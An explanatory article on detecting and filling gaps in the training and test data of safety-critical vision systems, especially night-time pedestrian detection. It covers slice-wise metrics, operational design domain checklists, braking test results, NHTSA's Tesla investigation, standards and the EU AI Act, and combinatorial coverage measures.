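# Finding and filling missing conditions, such as night, in the data of safety-critical vision systems

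## Why conditions missing from training data are a safety problem

Vision systems that brake a car for a pedestrian, warn a train driver of an obstacle on the track or find a runway for an approaching aircraft learn their task from many thousands of labelled images, and they work best on images that resemble them. Each system has an operational design domain, the stated set of conditions in which it should work. A dataset has a gap when it contains too few or no images of a condition in that domain, such as night, rain or fog. Engineers look for gaps by comparing datasets with lists of required conditions, and they fill them with images from cameras, simulators or generative models. Night is the standard example because it returns every day, is easy to define, and is when most pedestrian traffic deaths occur.

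### How a detector learns

A detector takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. It is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, people first draw the correct boxes on a large set of images. At each training step, the network processes a few of these images, a loss function turns the difference between the predicted and labelled boxes into one number, and an algorithm adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce that number. After many steps, engineers test the detector on images that were not used in training.

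A vision network turns an image into shorter lists of numbers called embeddings. Images that the network treats as similar have embeddings that lie close together. The embeddings of a street at noon and the same street at midnight can lie far apart, although a person would call them the same place. Training adjusts the network's parameters using only the examples provided, so good results on daytime images do not guarantee good results on images whose embeddings lie elsewhere. A difference between training images and the images met in operation is called domain shift when it lowers performance.

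The loss that training minimises is an average over all images. Grouped by condition, it reads

L = p(day) × L(day) + p(night) × L(night),

where p is the share of images and L the average loss in each group. With 5% night images, lowering the daytime loss by 0.01 improves the total as much as lowering the night loss by 0.19. Day and night have many visual features in common, so night performance usually gains something from daytime training too, but the pull of the optimisation is heavily towards the day.

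*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the car supplier Bosch, contrasts the equal weight that standard training gives each image with the safety definition of risk, which multiplies how often a situation occurs by how severe its consequences are. By that definition, a rare event with severe consequences can carry as much risk as a frequent mild one. Developers can account for severity in training by giving some images more weight or showing them more often. Neither method helps when the dataset has no images of a condition, because there is nothing to reweight or repeat.

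### Averages that hide a slice

The same averaging happens again in testing. Suppose that 95% of the test images show daytime and the detector misses 5% of the pedestrians in them, while 5% of the images show night and it misses 40%. If day and night images contain equally many pedestrians, the overall miss rate is

0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 40% = 4.75% + 2.00% = 6.75%.

The detector misses 40% of pedestrians at night, even though its overall miss rate looks respectable. Suppose a new version halves the daytime miss rate to 2.5% but raises the night miss rate to 60%. The overall miss rate would fall to about 5.4%, and a team that watches only this number would release the new version as an improvement.

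The average miss rate also depends on the mix of images. With the original detector, a car that meets 30% of its pedestrians at night would miss 15.5% of all pedestrians, more than twice the rate measured in the test. If the test set has no night images, the measured rate falls to 5%. This is quite likely to happen, because developers often split a single collection into training and test images, so whatever the collection lacks is missing from both.

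The remedy is to measure performance separately on each slice, meaning the subset of images that share a condition. Each slice needs enough images to give a reliable estimate. For example, a test set of 1,000 images with one pedestrian each may have only 50 images taken at night. If the detector misses 20 of those 50 pedestrians, the 95% confidence interval for its true miss rate at night is roughly 26% to 54%, which is too wide to distinguish a modest improvement from luck.

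Published results mostly use two summary scores, both of which are averages. A detection counts as correct when its box overlaps the labelled box by more than a set amount, often half of their combined area. Accepting detections with lower confidence finds more objects but raises more false alarms. Average precision summarises this trade-off for one class of object as a number from 0 to 1, the area under the curve that plots the share of detections that are correct against the share of objects found. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean over all classes, and higher is better. Researchers in pedestrian detection tend to prefer the log-average miss rate, which is the geometric mean of the share of pedestrians missed at several permitted false-alarm rates, usually nine between one per hundred images and one per image. Lower is better. Both scores combine day and night results unless researchers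 compute them separately for each condition.

### What night does to an image

Light reaches a camera sensor as single photons, and their number fluctuates at random. A pixel that collects N photons on average varies by about √N, so its signal-to-noise ratio is also about √N. Full daylight provides 10,000 lux or more, while an unlit road at night gets less than 1. At the same exposure, 10,000 times less light lowers the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 100. Headlights and longer exposures recover some of the lost signal, but longer exposures also blur moving objects. A car at 40 km/h moves 37 centimetres in a thirtieth of a second. Electronic amplification increases the noise along with the signal.

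Light is also distributed differently at night. Headlights illuminate only part of a dark scene, and low beams point downwards, so a pedestrian's shoes may be bright while the head and shoulders merge into the background. Oncoming headlights drive pixels to their maximum value, erasing all detail there, and stray light inside the lens spreads a haze over the surrounding image. Colours fade or take on the tint of the street lamps. A car whose body is recognisable by day may appear only as two red points.

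A detector can fail at night because its training data lacked night images, or because the camera cannot record enough detail in the dark. If the training data is the only problem, the image shows the pedestrian but the detector was not trained on images like it, so adding labelled night images should help. If the camera is the problem, the pedestrian's pixels differ from the background by less than the noise, and more training images cannot recover what the sensor did not capture. Fixing this requires better headlights, a more sensitive or thermal camera, an additional sensor such as radar, a lower speed, or an operational design domain that excludes the condition.

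A simple check is to show the recorded image to a human annotator. If the annotator can draw a box around the object and the detector cannot, the data or the training is the first thing to suspect. If the annotator fails too, more images of the same kind will probably not help much, and nobody could label them reliably. The check is imperfect because a network can sometimes combine faint traces that a person overlooks, particularly across several video frames.

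### How driving datasets came to show mostly day

The early public datasets were recorded almost entirely by day. KITTI, which shaped a decade of work on driving, contains only daytime drives recorded around Karlsruhe in 2011. Cityscapes (2016) covers 50 cities, also by day, and excludes heavy rain and snow by design. Later datasets include night, but in widely varying proportions. Night accounts for about 15% of the roughly 47,000 images in EuroCity Persons (2019), a pedestrian dataset from 12 European countries, and about 12% of the scenes in nuScenes (2020), which was recorded in Boston and Singapore. In BDD100K (2020), the share is about 40%.

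BDD100K has a high share of night images at least partly because its footage came from the dashboard cameras of ordinary drivers, who also drive after dark. A research car with a crew tends to go out during working hours and in good weather, when recording is easy and the images are quick to label, so its data can be skewed toward daytime without anyone deciding to exclude night. If such a dataset becomes the common benchmark, a detector can rank first without ever having processed a dark image.

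Developers now specify the mix of conditions in advance. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), from the chip company Qualcomm, lists lighting, weather and road type among the requirements for a driving dataset, alongside minimum numbers of objects and traffic signs. It describes collection as a planning problem in which a team tries to cover as many of the required conditions jointly as it can while driving as few kilometres as possible. The framework follows ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, and the paper counts weaker performance in scenarios absent from the training data among the risks that the specification addresses. However, Abrecht and colleagues argue that some gap between the data and the operating domain always remains, because the world varies without limit, any sample is finite, and some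 conditions occur far more often than others.

### Evidence from the road

Three-quarters of pedestrian deaths in the United States occur at night, according to *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. The article also reports that about 7,300 pedestrians were killed in 2021, nearly 80% more than in 2009. Weighting the invented detector above by deaths instead of images raises its miss rate from 6.75% to 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 40%, or about 31%. This figure illustrates the effect of the weighting and is not a forecast, since the deaths reflect the failings of human drivers as well as the danger of the situation.

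The same release reports the institute's first night ratings of pedestrian emergency braking, which stops a car when its sensors detect a person ahead. Cars drove at 12 to 37 mph (19 to 60 km/h) toward a dummy that was crossing the road or walking along its edge, with ambient light below 1 lux. Of 23 vehicles, 4 earned the top rating of superior, 7 earned advanced, 8 earned basic and 4 earned no credit. In daylight, 19 of the same 23 had earned superior or advanced. Only the Nissan Pathfinder avoided the dummy in both scenarios at every speed with both low and high beams. The day and night ratings are slightly less comparable than they appear because three of the vehicles rated basic used radar alone, and IIHS calculated their night ratings from the daytime test.

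Crash records show the same pattern as the track tests. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports that braking systems of this kind cut pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but have a negligible effect on dark roads. As in the arithmetic above, the average hid a condition in which there was almost no benefit.

Performance has since improved. According to AASHTO Journal, the news service of the American state highway officials' association, the motoring organisation AAA found that cars avoided the pedestrian in none of its night tests in 2019 and in 60% of them in 2025, so about four in ten still ended in an impact. IIHS gave manufacturers a reason to work on the problem by requiring a good rating at night for its highest award from 2023.

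None of these tests shows why a car failed. Kidd and Spivey (2025) came closer in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* by varying a pedestrian dummy's clothes and the light on the crosswalk. They drove three 2023 models at 40 km/h toward the adult dummy as it crossed the road. All three systems used cameras, and two also had radar. The Subaru Forester stopped in time in every trial but one. In IIHS's table of the results, the other two cars were much less consistent on low beams.

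| Average speed reduction | Black clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips on limbs and joints | White clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, no road lighting | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5, no road lighting | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

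When the dummy wore black on an unlit road, high beams raised the Honda's speed reduction from 0% to 40% and the Mazda's from 30% to 68%. The cameras may have had too little light without high beams, but the improvement also fits a lack of night training data, because a brighter scene looks more like a daytime image.

Unfamiliar appearance seems a likelier cause than poor light for the failures with reflective strips. The strips make a person brighter, and human drivers quickly recognise their moving pattern, yet neither car slowed, even under street lighting in which both had braked for plain black clothes. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have registered the strips as separate pieces instead of a human form, and they leave open whether the hardware is insufficient or the algorithms are too brittle. They also suspect that standard test dummies encourage manufacturers to design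 narrowly for the dummy's usual appearance. However, nobody outside the companies knows what images the systems learned from, and the study covers only three cars, with at most three trials per combination.

In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a camera-only driver-assistance system that a human must supervise. NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in March 2026. Its summary for the upgrade, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not recognise that glare or airborne obscurants had impaired its cameras, or it alerted the driver only immediately before impact. It also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla's analysis found that a later update might have affected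 three of the nine crashes. The case covered an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and was still an engineering analysis when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described it after a further crash in mid-October 2026.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, restricts the investigation to conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, such as fog, dust and glare. Ordinary darkness is excluded because, according to a footnote, headlights may clear it. The conditions that remain are close to the limits of the camera, and no dataset lets a camera see through thick dust. Training data still matters, because a network needs examples of dust to learn to recognise when dust has blinded the camera and the driver must take over.

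Abbaspour and colleagues put Tesla's collection at over 9 billion supervised miles by early 2026, but that total does not show how many of those miles were driven in fog. In its letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for details of the data used for two versions of the software that detects degraded vision. Tesla had until 12 August to state the size of the training, validation and test sets, the number of instances of fog, glare and airborne dust in each, and the dates on which Tesla expanded or changed the data.

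## Turning an operating domain into a checklist of conditions

NHTSA has asked Tesla to count the instances of fog and glare in its datasets. Tesla can do this only if someone has decided how thick mist must be to qualify as fog and has tagged the images accordingly. Such decisions start from the operational design domain, which developers often state in a few lines of plain language, for example "urban roads at up to 50 km/h, by day and night, except in snow". To turn this into a checklist, they choose the relevant scene attributes, split each into values, remove combinations that cannot occur, and write a data requirement for each remaining combination.

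### From a lighting condition to a data requirement

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, from the University of York (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), gives an example for lighting. The example vehicle operates at all hours, so its data should come from all times of day and from four light conditions: sunlight, cloud, rural roads with headlights, and urban street lighting.

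This is enough to stop a team from forgetting night altogether, but it is hard to check. The four conditions mix the state of the sky, artificial light sources and types of place, so a village street with one lamp at nightfall could fit two of them or none. One image per condition would also arguably satisfy the wording. Listing these attributes separately is clearer.

| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
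| Height of the sun | high (more than 10° above the horizon), low (0° to 10° above), twilight (0° to 6° below), night (more than 6° below) |
| Sky | clear, overcast |
| Street lighting | on, off or absent |
| The car's own headlights | off, low beam, high beam |

The values give 4 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 48 combinations. A developer might remove 12 with street lamps on in daylight, another 4 with high beams in daylight and 4 with headlights off at night, which leaves 28. Twelve of the 28 are in twilight, when lamps and headlights may each be on or off, although twilight lasts less than an hour at most latitudes where people drive. Each removal needs a written reason, because a combination removed by mistake will be missing from every later count. For example, removing all combinations with lamps on in daylight would leave out tunnels that are lit during the day.

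Each data requirement then needs a measurable minimum. One of the 28 might read: "The test set shall contain at least 300 pedestrians, from at least 20 separate drives, at twilight under a clear sky on unlit roads with low beams." If the detector found all 300 and the sightings were independent, the developer could be 95% confident that the detector's true miss rate in that condition was below about 1%. The requirement includes a minimum number of drives because 300 consecutive video frames may show a single person. At 300 each, meeting all 28 requirements would take 8,400 pedestrians.

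The choice of attributes should follow from what can go wrong. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through the complete chain for a camera that reads road signs. It starts with the number of stop signs the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles. It then derives a requirement to detect a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, and from that a mean average precision of at least 0.90. The detector must hold this score across several levels of rain, fog, glare angle, ambient light, sign obscuration and sign damage, and the dataset must represent each viable combination of those levels.

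That last step is demanding because the levels multiply to 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations before anyone removes the impossible ones, and to 74,304 if each must appear for all 43 classes of sign. The example dataset has about 52,000 images, too few to include one of each. Engineers therefore often count pairs or triples of values instead. Hawkins checks how the features are distributed and finds too few images with heavy rain.

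### Where to cut a continuous attribute

In Hawkins's example, ambient light is normal, bright or dark, with no value for dusk. Light, sun angle and rainfall rate all vary continuously, and the York guide advises developers to justify the levels they divide such quantities into.

On a clear evening, illuminance falls from about 400 lux at sunset to about 3 lux when the sun is 6° below the horizon, which takes 30 to 45 minutes in central Europe. During this time, street lamps come on and the sky stays brighter than the people and cars in front of it. A detector that works at noon and midnight may not work in these conditions.

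Clock time is a poor guide to the light. The height h of the sun follows from the latitude φ, the sun's declination δ (which depends on the date) and the hour angle H, which grows by 15° for every hour after solar noon:

sin h = sin φ sin δ + cos φ cos δ cos H.

The tag "evening" can cover both daylight and darkness. At 50° north, seven hours after solar noon, the sun is about 9° above the horizon at midsummer and 27° below it at midwinter. Most recordings include a time and a position, so a developer can compute the sun's height even for untagged images. Cloud can also cut the light by a factor of ten or so, which is a reason to record illuminance too.

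Two invented datasets of 10,000 images each illustrate the effect of the cut point. The crew that recorded dataset A kept driving for a while after sunset, then stopped. For dataset B, one crew stopped at sunset and another started in full darkness.

| How the checklist divides the light | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Day and night, cut at sunset | 9,000 day, 1,000 night | 9,000 day, 1,000 night |
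| Day and night, cut at 6° below the horizon | 9,900 day, 100 night | 9,000 day, 1,000 night |
| Day, twilight and night | 9,000 day, 900 twilight, 100 night | 9,000 day, 0 twilight, 1,000 night |

Suppose the requirement is 500 images for each value. With the cut at sunset, both datasets pass, although A has almost no darkness and B has no dusk. Moving the cut to 6° below the horizon makes A fail, but B still passes. B's lack of dusk images shows up only if twilight is a separate value.

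Rain causes similar trouble because agencies use the same words for different rates. On the usual American scale, rain is heavy above 7.6 millimetres per hour, while the UK Met Office sets the boundary for steady rain at 4. Rain at 5 millimetres per hour is therefore moderate in one dataset and heavy in another, and a team that merges them by label may think it has more heavy rain than it does.

Dividing conditions more finely reveals more gaps, but each new value multiplies the number of combinations, and some of the new gaps will not affect the detector's performance. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, suggests splitting a class of situations until the system is likely to fail equally often throughout it. The rule is a little circular, because the developer needs failure rates to draw up the list that will be used to measure them, and Wiesbrock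 concedes that developers with realistic resources can hardly apply it systematically. A developer can still sensibly start with rough divisions, measure performance along the continuous scale, and divide again where performance changes. In Hawkins's example, the chosen model keeps the required score up to a simulated haze of strength 0.5, so a boundary there would mark a real change in performance. Redrawing boundaries is easier if the team has stored the sun's height or the rainfall rate as a number with each image, rather than only the words "day" and "light rain".

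### Taxonomies for roads and parameters for aircraft

Developers of road vehicles can take their attributes from a published taxonomy. BSI PAS 1883, a British specification from 2020, and ISO 34503, the international standard that followed in 2023, both sort conditions under three headings. Scenery covers roads, junctions and structures. Environmental conditions include weather, airborne particles and illumination, and dynamic elements include other traffic. A common taxonomy helps developers avoid missing an attribute and compare operating domains, but they still have to decide how finely to divide each attribute for a particular camera. Hawkins therefore takes the structure from ISO 34503 and adds detail as the team learns which features affect the detector's output.

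Taxonomies of the outside world tend to leave out the camera. In *Towards Safer Cities*, Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026) plan datasets for city trucks and trams, whose cameras can sit higher than a car's and so capture the same street differently. They start from a six-layer model of the driving scene, from the road network to weather and digital information, and add the vehicle and its sensors. They then compare the defined domain with the recorded one. They find that existing datasets rarely annotate exact environmental conditions, and that a weather archive can supply only a rough estimate afterwards.

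*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) defines an operational design domain as a region in a space of parameters. Each parameter has a permitted range and, where relevant, a distribution showing how often its values occur. For optical sensors, the parameters can include brightness, contrast and blur. These describe the image itself, so they capture the combined effect of dusk, cloud and lens.

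Their example is an aircraft's take-off phase, with speeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. Nominal data lie inside this region, edge cases on its boundary, feasible corner cases at its vertices and outliers beyond it. Because there is too little take-off data from below sea level, the learned model's domain starts at altitude zero, and the rest of the system has to handle lower altitudes. A developer of road vision systems could treat dusk the same way, excluding it from the detector's domain until enough images exist. The example also includes a mistake in the speed range. Heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off, so the range is wrong unless the designers meant to exclude them, and the error will show up in operation.

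EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has made these concepts part of its approach to AI. Werner (2026), in work for the German Aerospace Center (DLR) titled *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, derives the domain of the learned component from a description of how people will use the system, the conditions in which the whole system operates, and a breakdown of the system's functions. Werner tries the method on collision avoidance.

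### Completeness and representativeness

A checklist shows whether a dataset is complete, meaning that it contains every required condition, but not whether it is representative, meaning that conditions appear as often as they do in operation. A dataset with equal numbers of noon, dusk and foggy midnight images may be complete, but it overrepresents foggy midnights.

Wiesbrock uses an example to show why proportions matter in a test. A classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports an accuracy of 94%, while another reverses the numbers and reports 86%, although both have tested every required class. In Germany, where Wiesbrock puts the ratio of dogs to cats at about 3 to 4, the correct figure is 90.7%.

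The overall miss rate in operation is

R = Σ p(c) × m(c),

where p(c) is the share of operation spent in condition c and m(c) is the miss rate there. If condition c makes up a share q(c) of the test set, the tester can correct the result by giving each image the weight p(c)/q(c). For the invented detector described earlier, a test set with as many pedestrians at night as by day gives a miss rate of 22.5%, and weighting corrects this to the 15.5% expected in a car that meets 30% of its pedestrians at night. The correction fails when q(c) is zero. Wrong proportions can thus be repaired with arithmetic, provided someone knows the right ones, whereas a missing condition needs new images.

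Testers have good reason to oversample rare conditions. If one pedestrian in 500 appears in fog, a representative test set of 10,000 pedestrians contains about 20 in fog, too few to reliably distinguish a 10% miss rate from a 30% one. Adding several hundred more pedestrians in fog gives a usable estimate for that condition, and weighting them down to their operational share keeps the overall estimate unbiased.

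Wiesbrock proposes a way to obtain the weights from an ontology. An ontology is a formal description of the things that can occur in a domain, with their properties and relations. Engineers already use ontologies to list driving and rail scenes, but an ordinary ontology can record only whether a combination is possible, so Wiesbrock adds probabilities. Engineers usually specify these in a table of conditional probabilities, which grows quickly. If pedestrian density has four levels and depends on four levels of rain, four of temperature and three of light, the table has 48 rows with three free numbers in each, or 144 in all. In Wiesbrock's method, the engineer states only how common each value is overall and describes the dependencies with simple functions, such as one that lowers pedestrian density in rain. An algorithm then computes the remaining probabilities.

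The report demonstrates this on parts of a rail domain, including weather, tracks and signals. It argues that a rough statistical model is better than none, citing earlier experiments on a simple example. It does not show that engineers can estimate the frequencies for a whole railway well enough to support a safety claim. Even with perfect frequencies, representative testing requires many cases. Estimating a failure rate of 1% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 random cases by Wiesbrock's formula, and estimating a rate of 0.01% with the same relative precision takes about 150,000.

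The sources disagree about how to balance training data. Wiesbrock wants it to follow operational proportions too, since imbalance distorts what a network learns. Hawkins asks for an equal number of images of each road sign, and to achieve this the example team discards surplus speed-limit signs and merges rare wildlife warnings into one class. Hawkins's approach is better where the rare condition is dangerous, because night images that make up only 5% of the training set contribute little to the loss and so have little effect on the parameters. However, a detector trained on an artificial mix may misjudge how common things are and raise more false alarms by day. The safest approach is to increase the share of rare conditions in the training set and then test the detector on weighted or representative data.

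Verification is a separate task, for which Hawkins and colleagues ask an independent team to look for realistic ways the model may fail. These include combinations that ordinary recording would hardly ever capture, such as high beams in fog on an icy road with an oncoming car in the wrong lane. The resulting test set is deliberately unrepresentative, so the model's failure rate on it is a poor estimate of its failure rate on the road.

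### What standards and the law require

ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers of road vehicles to define a lifecycle for each dataset, analyse the dataset for insufficiencies that could violate a safety requirement, and trace every dataset requirement back to a safety requirement. The dataset properties it lists include completeness, representativeness and independence. Splitting consecutive video frames between training and test sets violates independence. Abbaspour and colleagues give missing night images as an example of incompleteness when the operating domain includes night. They also describe how analysts can look for such faults by applying guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each kind of data.

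The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for machine learning in any sector. Its second part defines measures for characteristics including completeness, balance, diversity and representativeness, and leaves users to set the thresholds. Completeness in this series mainly concerns missing values, records and labels. A dataset without a single night image could therefore get a perfect completeness score, and only the diversity or representativeness measures would reveal the gap.

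Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Developers must account for the setting in which people will use the system, identify data gaps that prevent compliance, and work out how to address them. The article sets no numerical requirements and does not mention lighting or weather.

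It applies to high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, has postponed its application from 2 August 2026.

| Text | Whom it binds | From when |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Nobody by law; developers adopt it by choice or by contract | Published December 2024 |
| ISO/IEC 5259 series | Nobody by law | Published from 2024 |
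| Article 10, stand-alone systems in Annex III of the Act | Developers of, for example, safety components in road traffic management | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 10, products in Annex I, Section A | Developers of, for example, safety components in lifts or medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A system whose type is on the market before the new obligations take effect for it may stay on the market without meeting them until its design changes significantly.

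Article 10 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft. The EU's laws on vehicle approval and civil aviation are listed in Section B of Annex I, along with those on rail and marine equipment. The amended Article 2(2), as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies only a handful of the Act's articles to products under these laws, and Article 10 is not among them. The obligations that start in August 2028 are for Section A, as the law firm Cuatrecasas confirms in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, from ERTICO, a European partnership for intelligent transport, lists vehicle safety components among the systems with obligations from that date, which is incorrect for cars that need type approval.

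The requirements can still reach these sectors indirectly, because the European Commission must take them into account when it writes new rules under the sector laws. The Omnibus also moves machinery into Section B and obliges the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. In aviation, EASA has responded to the Act's high-risk requirements by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it opened for comment on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). These specifications are a generic framework, and a second proposal, planned for 2026, is meant to add them to the rules for each branch of aviation.

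### Conditions that no list contains

The main objection to this approach is that no list can cover everything in an open world, and most people who write the lists agree. Wiesbrock calls it impossible to enumerate every conceivable driving situation. Hawkins and colleagues doubt that most practical systems can achieve completeness even for the listed conditions. Their small example, with 43 road signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of occlusion, already has 16,856 combinations. They ask developers to identify the empty combinations and explain why these do not endanger the system, but developers can do this only for attributes they thought to list.

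The reflective strips in Kidd and Spivey's braking tests show how this happens. A dataset could contain thousands of pedestrians in every combination of the lighting table above but none wearing reflective strips, and the checklist would show no gap. Kaakai and colleagues use the term "novelty data" for a related case, in which data lie within the domain as its parameters define it but would lie outside it if an omitted parameter were included. An example would be a street full of smoke at noon, in a domain defined only by sunlight and rain.

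These cases show that a full checklist does not make a system safe. The checklist remains useful, though, because datasets still lack conditions that are easy to list, such as night, dusk, rain and fog. ISO/PAS 8800 also treats the dataset as something to revise when deployment reveals a weakness, so clothing can be added as an attribute after the first test with reflective strips. But someone may have to be hit before the list grows, so engineers also search the data itself for unlisted conditions.

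Randomly sampling images within each condition also gives some protection against attributes missing from the checklist. If the images of pedestrians at night are a random sample from real operation, reflective strips appear in them about as often as on the road, and the measured miss rate includes their effect even though no one has listed clothing as an attribute. Staged recordings and generated images lack this protection because their variation comes only from their makers' choices or the generator's training data.

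## Measuring coverage by counting conditions and their combinations

Once every image is tagged for each attribute on a team's checklist, whether by an annotator, from the recording log or by an automatic tagger, the team can look for gaps largely by counting. The simplest method is to count the images for each condition separately, which is enough to reveal the most basic gaps. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a survey of perception for automated vehicles, finds that several widely used driving benchmarks include night and rain, but fewer explicitly document fog, snow, glare or reflections from a wet road.

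Counts of single conditions do not show how often conditions occur together. For example, a hypothetical dataset has 10,000 images, of which 20% show night and 10% show rain. If rain were as common by night as by day, the dataset would contain 10,000 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 200 images of rainy nights. A cross-tabulation, which counts the images for each combination of two attributes' values, shows only 12.

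| | Rain | Dry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 12 | 1,988 | 2,000 |
| Day | 988 | 7,012 | 8,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The figure of 200 is a reference point, not a target. In many places rain falls about as often by night as by day, so a count of 12 probably means the crew seldom recorded on rainy nights. A shortage of images with an icy road and a high summer sun would be expected, because the two rarely occur together. For each pair of conditions that falls short, someone has to judge whether the shortage comes from the weather or from how the images were collected.

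As with the data requirements, the table should count pedestrians and separate drives as well as images, because the 12 rainy-night images could be successive frames of one person. Kroth and colleagues use the missing entries to plan what to record next.

### From tables to a percentage

Ten attributes give 45 such tables, and a gap may involve three attributes at once. Coverage measures condense all this into one number. In the notation of Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, the t-wise coverage of a dataset D is

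CCᵗ(D) = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|,

where Uᵗ is the set of all valid combinations of t values from different attributes, Dᵗ is the set of those that appear in D at least once, and the bars stand for the number of members.

Suppose the checklist has three attributes, which are time (day, dusk, night), weather (clear, rain, fog) and road (city, country). There are 8 single values, 21 pairs of values (9 for time and weather, 6 for time and road, and 6 for weather and road) and 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 full combinations. Now suppose a dataset contains every combination except those with fog at dusk or at night. All 8 values are present, so one-way coverage is 100%. Two pairs are missing, so pairwise coverage is 19/21, or 90%. Each missing pair rules out two full combinations, one in the city and one in the country, so full coverage is 14/18, or 78%.

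A larger t exposes more gaps but requires more images. Nine images, one for each pairing of time and weather, can cover all 21 pairs if the road type varies suitably among them, even though they include only half of the 18 full combinations. Engineers use pairwise coverage because it needs fewer images than full coverage.

The method comes from software testing, where case studies found that most failures depend on a single input value or on a few values together. Tests that include every pair of values should therefore catch most faults. This argument only partly applies to neural networks. A program that mishandles a pair of inputs usually does so every time, so one test reveals the fault. But a detector may find nine out of ten pedestrians on rainy nights, and a single image is then little evidence of how well it works. Cody and colleagues accept that, for this reason, testing a combination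 once may be inadequate. It is also unclear how far vision failures depend on pairs of conditions. In Kidd and Spivey's braking tests, the result varied with the clothing, the street lighting and the headlight beam, and testing every pair would not require testing every combination of the three.

### A pedestrian at a crossing, and Cityscapes

Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues applied the method at Bosch in *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* (2020). In their scenario, based on the pedestrian tests of the European safety-rating programme Euro NCAP, a child crosses the road at an intersection in front of an approaching car. They described the scenario with ten attributes: time of day, fog, street condition, sky, rain, reflections on the road, shadows on the road, and the pedestrian's type, pose and contrast with the background.

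The values can be combined in 11,520 ways. The team added a rule that a wet or icy road always shows reflections, which removes 2,304 combinations and leaves 9,216. The rule removes only two of the 323 pairs of values (wet without reflections and icy without reflections), leaving 321. Given the attributes and the rule, the open-source program PICT produced 21 test descriptions that together contain all 321 pairs. The list could be at most one shorter, because the two attributes with the most values have five and four, and each of their 20 pairings needs a separate description.

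| Values combined (t) | Valid combinations to cover | Test descriptions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 321 | 21 |
| 3 | 2,217 | 73 |
| 4 | 9,866 | 210 |
| 5 | 29,600 | 544 |
| 6 | 60,704 | 1,224 |
| 8 | 75,424 | 4,393 |

Each description specifies what a camera crew or simulator operator should produce, for example a child on foot in high contrast to the background, by day, on a dry road under a cloudy sky. PICT can also start from images that already exist. The team had eight scenes, which covered 175 of the 321 pairs, or 54.5%. PICT generated 15 more descriptions to cover the remaining pairs, which brought the total to 23 images, two more than starting afresh would have required.

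To imitate collection without a plan, the team drew test descriptions at random, 100 times for each sample size. With 21 random tests, about 28 pairs (9%) were missing. With 50 tests, about 3 were missing, and with 100 tests, usually none, though sometimes one or two. Random collection therefore needed nearly five times as many images to usually cover every pair.

On a real road the disadvantage would be much larger, because the experiment sampled the model's values without accounting for how rare they are in traffic. If 1% of driving time is foggy, 10% is at night, and the two are independent, one image in 1,000 shows a foggy night. A sample of 1,000 independent images then has a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of containing no foggy night, and reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 images. Independent images have to come from separate occasions, so a crew cannot collect them by leaving the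 camera running.

Gladisch and colleagues then measured two existing driving datasets. Detailed tags for weather and lighting were not available, so they used the label maps, which assign each pixel to an object class. For Cityscapes, they treated each of 34 classes as an attribute with two values, present (at least 50 pixels) or absent. The classes form 561 pairs, each with four combinations of values, for a total of 2,244 combinations. The training set covered 89.8% of these and the validation set 82.9%. A2D2, a larger dataset from Audi with 10,557 labelled images, covered 96.4% of the combinations for a similar list of 38 classes.

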